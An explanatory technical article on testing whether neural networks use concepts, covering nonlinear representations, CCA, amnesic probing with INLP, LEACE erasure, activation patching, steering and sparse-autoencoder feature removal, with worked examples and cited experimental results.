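Suppose two units have independent activations a and b, each equally often 1 and −1, and the concept is their product, c = ab, which is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The covariance of c with each activation is 0, so the canonical correlation is 0. Yet a later nonlinear layer can compute c exactly, and the output may depend only on c. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the hard feature is whether the sum of four binary inputs is odd, which is the same problem with four variables. If the inputs are independent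 and equally often 0 and 1, their canonical correlation with this feature is 0, even though the network's accuracy is perfect.

Networks can also store a concept in the size of an activation instead of its direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) describes recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored each position's token at a different order of magnitude, rather like the digits of a decimal number. Csordás and colleagues could change the tokens by learning the scale for each position, but could not assign the tokens to separate linear subspaces. Larger networks did develop linear representations.

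A simplified version of this code shows how low the correlation can be. Let a single unit have activation

x = s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.01s₃

where each s is independently 1 or −1. The correlation between x and s₃ is only 0.01. But a network can recover s₃ without error: the sign of x gives s₁, subtracting s₁ leaves a number whose sign gives s₂, and subtracting 0.1s₂ leaves 0.01s₃.

Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result looks meaningless to anyone without the key. A system that worked this way could use a concept at every step while no practical probe could find it. They note that such computation is too slow for many purposes, which may be a clue to why trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

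*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives another reason to expect linear formats. A typical layer begins with a linear function of its input, so it can read a linearly represented feature in one step, while a nonlinearly represented one takes more steps. A network that uses a nonlinearly stored concept will therefore often convert it to a linear form in a later layer. This makes a low correlation in every layer stronger evidence that the network does not use the concept than a low correlation in one layer, which is only weak evidence.

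A concept can also be spread over positions, as the count seems to be in the middle layers of the vision transformer. Suppose an image has 49 patches, each of which independently may or may not contain a shape, and one unit per patch encodes whether it does. The total count correlates with any single unit at only 1/√49, or about 0.14. If X includes all 49 units, the canonical correlation is 1. Averaging the activations over the patches would also give 1 here, but it would fail for a concept that depends on where the shapes are. Before concluding that a concept is absent, researchers should check whether X includes all the positions available to later layers.

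## Which interventions test whether the network uses the concept?

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and measure how the output changes. They usually use erasure, which removes information about the concept, activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input, or steering, which shifts the activations in a chosen direction.

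### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, carried out the first large erasure test of a language model. They reasoned that if BERT uses part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less accurately once that information is gone. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Run labelled text through BERT and save the last layer's activations for each word.
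2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
3. Project the activations so that nothing remains along the classifier's weight vectors.
4. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Feed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Steps 2 to 4 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Because almost any edit does some damage, the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and BERT got 94 percent of words right before any edit. The accuracies in the table are percentages.

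| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Words right after random removal | Words right after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

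A probe could identify the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but erasing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT apparently did not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. It may use them earlier, since erasing them from some middle layers reduced its accuracy when the word to be predicted was masked.

The clearest evidence of use comes from erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags, which reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words from 57 to 33 percent. Removing random directions reduced it only to 55 percent. Most of the loss was in grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

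For grammatical relations, erasure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the network uses these relations.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters, because the rank correlation between accuracy and damage across the six properties was close to zero. But they used the raw damage, which depends heavily on the number of directions removed. If we subtract the damage caused by the random control, the rank correlation is about 0.6. Six properties are too few to distinguish either value from zero, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion than the correlation.

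In a second control, the researchers gave the erased labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97 percent for the 12 tags but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other information as well.

### LEACE removes the subspace that CCA finds

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023), Belrose and colleagues derive the smallest edit to the activations that prevents linear classifiers from detecting a concept. They first prove that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activations. For one-hot labels, this condition means that every unit has zero covariance with every label.

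If all classes have the same average activations, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average convex loss than a constant guess. Replacing each input's activations with its class average cannot increase the classifier's average loss, but when those averages are equal, the classifier receives the same input every time and can only guess. This guarantee does not cover every measure of performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank members of one class above those of another when their averages are equal.

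For an input with activations x and mean activations μ, the edit is

r(x) = x − Σxx^(1/2) P Σxx^(-1/2) (x − μ)

LEACE whitens the activations, projects them onto the subspace spanned by the columns of Σxx^(-1/2) Σxy, converts the result back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original activations.

CCA finds the same subspace. It takes the singular value decomposition of M = Σxx^(-1/2) Σxy Σyy^(-1/2). Multiplying by Σyy^(-1/2) on the right only mixes the columns of Σxx^(-1/2) Σxy, so the subspace they span doesn't change. The left singular vectors of M with non-zero singular values also span it, and these are the canonical directions of the whitened activations. LEACE therefore removes exactly the directions that have a non-zero canonical correlation with the labels.

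We can also write the edit in terms of the canonical weights. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the activation weights, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the corresponding variates for this input, centred and scaled to variance 1. Then

r(x) = x − (Σxx a₁) u₁ − (Σxx a₂) u₂ − …

with one term for each non-zero canonical correlation.

After the edit, the covariance between activations and labels is Σxy − Σxx^(1/2) P Σxx^(-1/2) Σxy. P projects onto the column space of Σxx^(-1/2) Σxy, so it leaves that matrix unchanged and the two terms cancel. M is then zero, and so is every canonical correlation. The correlations are exactly zero only on the data used to fit the edit, and small ones may remain in new data.

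LEACE removes a direction completely whether its canonical correlation is 0.9 or 0.01. It removes one direction for a concept with two classes, and up to K − 1 for a concept with K classes. Erasing the identity of 500 words from a 768-unit layer could therefore remove 499 dimensions, including some that correlate with word identity only by chance. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the concept has as many dimensions as the activations. Every direction covaries with the concept, some only weakly, so LEACE sets all the activations to zero.

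### Weights and patterns

In the two-unit layer (h1 = z + e and h2 = e), the canonical weights are (1, −1). Multiplying them by Σxx gives (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts the variate, z, from unit 1 and nothing from unit 2. The activations become (e, e). If the readout is y = h2, the erasure leaves the output unchanged at e, which correctly shows that the network does not use z.

Trying to erase the concept by projecting out the canonical weights instead would add it to unit 2. The component of the activations along (1, −1) is z/2 in unit 1 and −z/2 in unit 2. Removing it leaves e + z/2 in both units. The output changes from e to e + z/2, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses z.

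The table compares these edits with mean projection, which removes the direction between the class averages, which is (1, 0) here. The readout y = h1 + h2 depends on z.

| Edit | Unit 1, unit 2 | Canonical correlation with z | Output if y = h2 | Output if y = h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | z + e, e | 1 | e | z + 2e |
| LEACE | e, e | 0 | e | 2e |
| Mean projection | 0, e | 0 | e | e |
| Projection along the weights | e + z/2, e + z/2 | 0.05 | e + z/2 | z + 2e |

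Projecting along the weights gives the wrong answer for both readouts, because it changes the output that does not depend on z and leaves the one that does unchanged. It also does not fully erase z. INLP uses this kind of projection, which helps explain why it needs so many rounds. In the two-unit layer, a second round would remove the only remaining direction and set both units to zero.

Mean projection erases the concept but also discards the noise in unit 1. Its average squared change to the activations is 101, compared with 1 for LEACE. When y = h1 + h2, mean projection removes half of the e in the output along with z, which exaggerates the effect of the concept.

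The vector (1, 0), which LEACE uses for the two-unit layer, is what Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern. It describes how strongly each unit reflects the extracted signal. If w is a weight vector and s is the signal it extracts, the pattern is

pattern = Σxx w / var(s)

These are also the coefficients from regressing each unit on s. Haufe and colleagues prove that only these coefficients split the activations into a pattern multiplied by s and a remainder that is uncorrelated with s. LEACE subtracts the first part for each canonical variate. Researchers therefore need weights to read a concept from the activations and patterns to edit it. The weights and patterns point in the same direction if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in a real layer.

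Concept activation vectors have the same problem, since researchers often take them from a classifier's weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) simulates a concept that lies entirely along one axis and multiplies the values on that axis by 1,000. The classifier's weight on that axis becomes much smaller, so its weight vector turns away from the concept even though the concept is now more prominent. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also distinguishes the weights from the pattern in vision networks, calling them the decoding direction and the encoding direction.

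### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after each edit, compared with 94.1 percent before any edit.

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
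|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence of use. With LEACE, erasure did more damage than the control every time, but the effects were much smaller than in the original study. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 7 percentage points instead of 87, so most of the original loss probably came from removing nearly the whole layer.

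The choice of method also affects which layer seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, again with the words visible. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 and had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes, by contrast, decode part of speech most easily from earlier layers.

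They also erased part of speech from the input to every layer of seven larger language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in order, from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations in later layers. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. An orthogonal projection that did not adjust for correlations between units raised it to 3.24, so using only that method would have overestimated the effect.

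This is good evidence that the models depend on the directions LEACE removed, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. A model that used only word frequencies would score 2.66. Losing part of speech should not make a language model worse than that, because it would still have a great deal of information about the meaning and topic of the text. The edits probably also put the later layers into states that never occurred in training. In early experiments, scrubbing made activations in some layers grow until the model's output was no longer a valid number, and Belrose and colleagues had to limit this growth.

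### Activation patching

Activation patching compares runs of the network on two inputs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used it on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". The right continuation is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on this clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupt prompt that has different names but is otherwise the same.
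3. Repeat the corrupt run, replacing the activations of one component with those saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards its value in the clean run.

The usual score is

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

where each term is the difference between the network's scores for the two names. A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. One attention head, a component that copies information between positions, had a recovery of 1.02 on its own. This head, in layer 9, was already known from earlier research on the same task.

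If recovery is high, the later layers respond to something in the copied activations. But patching copies everything the component contains, so the two inputs should differ only in the concept. Suppose we copy both units of the two-unit layer from an input with different values, z′ and e′. If y = h2, the output changes from e to e′. This looks like an effect of the concept, but it comes entirely from the noise. With matched inputs, where e′ = e, the output does not change.

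When matched inputs are not available, researchers can patch only the part of the activations related to the concept. With the pattern Σxx a and variates u and u′ from the two inputs, the edit is

x + (Σxx a)(u′ − u)

In the two-unit layer this gives (z′ + e, e), and again y = h2 does not change.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a demanding test of this kind. They trained a recurrent network with 192 hidden units to predict the motion of two colliding objects. To find how the network represents a change in velocity, they compared its hidden states for pairs of simulations that differed only in one velocity. They reduced these differences to four directions and edited the hidden state once along them. The network then had to predict the altered motion for the next 12 steps without further help.

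The edit also had to do better than no edit, a random edit and an edit meant for a different target. Edits to velocity passed, but edits to position failed the controls for specificity. Without those controls, the researchers might have counted any change in the predicted motion as a success.

### Steering

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. If this changes the output as intended, and adding a random direction of the same length does not, the chosen direction can influence the output.

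*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have information about the next event in a story before writing it. A linear probe could predict, better than chance, whether the next event would change the relationship between characters. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracted it, at every step while the model wrote a new story. In OLMo, an open 32-billion-parameter model, adding the direction produced a larger share of relationship-changing events, and subtracting it produced a smaller share. Gemma did not respond this way in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, although the probes were more accurate overall on Gemma than on OLMo.

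Gemma may still use the information despite this result, because the direction came from the probe's weights and not from a pattern. In the two-unit layer, adding the weights (1, −1) raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2 by the same amount, so the output y = h1 + h2 stays the same even though it depends on z. Repeating the test on Gemma with the corresponding pattern would be a fairer comparison.

The positive result for OLMo is also limited, because steering changed the events in both intended ways only at strengths of 16 and 32 times the normal standard deviation along the direction, and it made some of the stories worse. Activations almost never get that far from their average without steering. The experiment shows that OLMo's output can respond to this direction, but not that ordinary variation along it affects which events OLMo writes.

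A better test of normal use is to remove the variation already there. Some steering methods do this by subtracting the activations' component along the difference between class averages. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this subtraction is the same as LEACE if the activations have a mean of zero and are white, meaning the units are uncorrelated with variance 1. Otherwise, as in the two-unit layer, the subtraction removes more than it has to.

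### Removing parts of a probe

A probe's direction usually combines many kinds of information, and the network may use only some of them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) separates these kinds of information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. The collection had 16,384 features, and the activations came from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

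The researchers told the model to give the wrong answer when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each one aligned with a truthfulness probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Removing the features near the top of both rankings (the shared features) changed far more answers than removing those near the top of only the probe's ranking. Removing 16 shared features changed 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent.

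The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features.

Further tests with several ways of choosing 16 features show that the probe was more useful than this comparison suggests.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
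| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features in the second row also come from the probe, but the researchers selected them by both how active they are and their alignment. This method used no information about the model's output, but it found features that mattered more than the shared ones. The probe's direction as a whole also affected the answers. This may be partly because the researchers obtained it by regressing the activations on the truth labels, which makes it a pattern rather than classifier weights.

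It is less clear that these features represent truth. In one test with 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Most changes were likely to go that way because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate, 12 percent compared with 4 percent of "False" answers. A feature that only made the word "True" more likely would produce the same result. To rule this out, the researchers could ask the model to answer with other words, or to use the fact in a longer text.

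### Correlated concepts

Erasing one concept also removes part of any other concept that correlates with it. Suppose two units in a layer carry concepts c and d, which each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.9. Erasing c with LEACE changes the activations from (c, d) to (0, d − 0.9c). If the readout is y = d, the network does not use c, but the erasure still removes 81 percent of the variance in its output.

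Erasing d as well reduces the output to zero, which gives a useful comparison. Researchers can also fit the edit only to the part of c that d does not predict, as in partial CCA. This changes the activations to (0.9d, d), and the output stays the same, as it should. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a related method, SPLINCE, which removes a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the labels for the network's task. All of these remedies require the researcher to know about d or the task and have labels for it.

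Part of speech probably has this problem with individual words. A few words such as "the" and "a" make up most determiners, so moving the average determiner to the overall average also removes much of what distinguishes "the" from other words. This may be one reason erasure does so much damage to grammatical words. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased the 12 tags with LEACE, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on determiners but did not fall on nouns or verbs.

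Removing random directions is a weak control for LEACE. Twelve random directions out of 768 carry little information, so removing them has almost no effect, whereas LEACE removes directions that distinguish common words. A stricter control would give each word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes, and then erase the random tags with LEACE. If this did as much damage as erasing the real tags, the damage would have little to do with grammar.

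In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues propose two scores for checking an edit. Completeness measures how thoroughly the edit changes the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changes other concepts. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calculates selectivity from a separate probe for another concept:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's predicted probabilities) / (largest possible change)

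An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness, so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. The two goals often conflict. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful edits may remove a concept more completely but also do more collateral damage. The scores cover only concepts that have a trained probe, so an edit can look selective while damaging something nobody has labelled.

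### When erasure has no effect

If erasure leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the concept in a form that the edit did not remove. LEACE removes only linear information, so it would change nothing in the earlier example where the concept is the product of two units, even if the output depended entirely on that product.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends LEACE to remove differences between classes in how the units vary and correlate. The simplest version edits each class differently, which can add class information to the activations. Applying the same edit to every input avoids this problem but removes only some of the class information.

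Later layers can also recover an erased concept. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers of BERT and trained probes on the layers after it. When the input words were unmasked, the probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. The later layers may have recovered the part of speech from nonlinear information, or from special tokens that the edit had not changed. Erasing the concept from every layer prevents most of this recovery, but the damage from the edits accumulates.

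Networks often have several ways of producing the same output. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 and found features that were active for particular names. Removing such a feature lowered the network's preference for the corresponding name, so the feature affected the output. Yet after he removed 15 of these features at once, GPT-2 still chose the right name in 98 percent of prompts. The 15 features explained only 31 percent of the variance in the activations, so the remaining variance could have included other information about the names. The margin between the two names was a more sensitive measure than accuracy here, because a network can lose part of its evidence for an answer and still give it.
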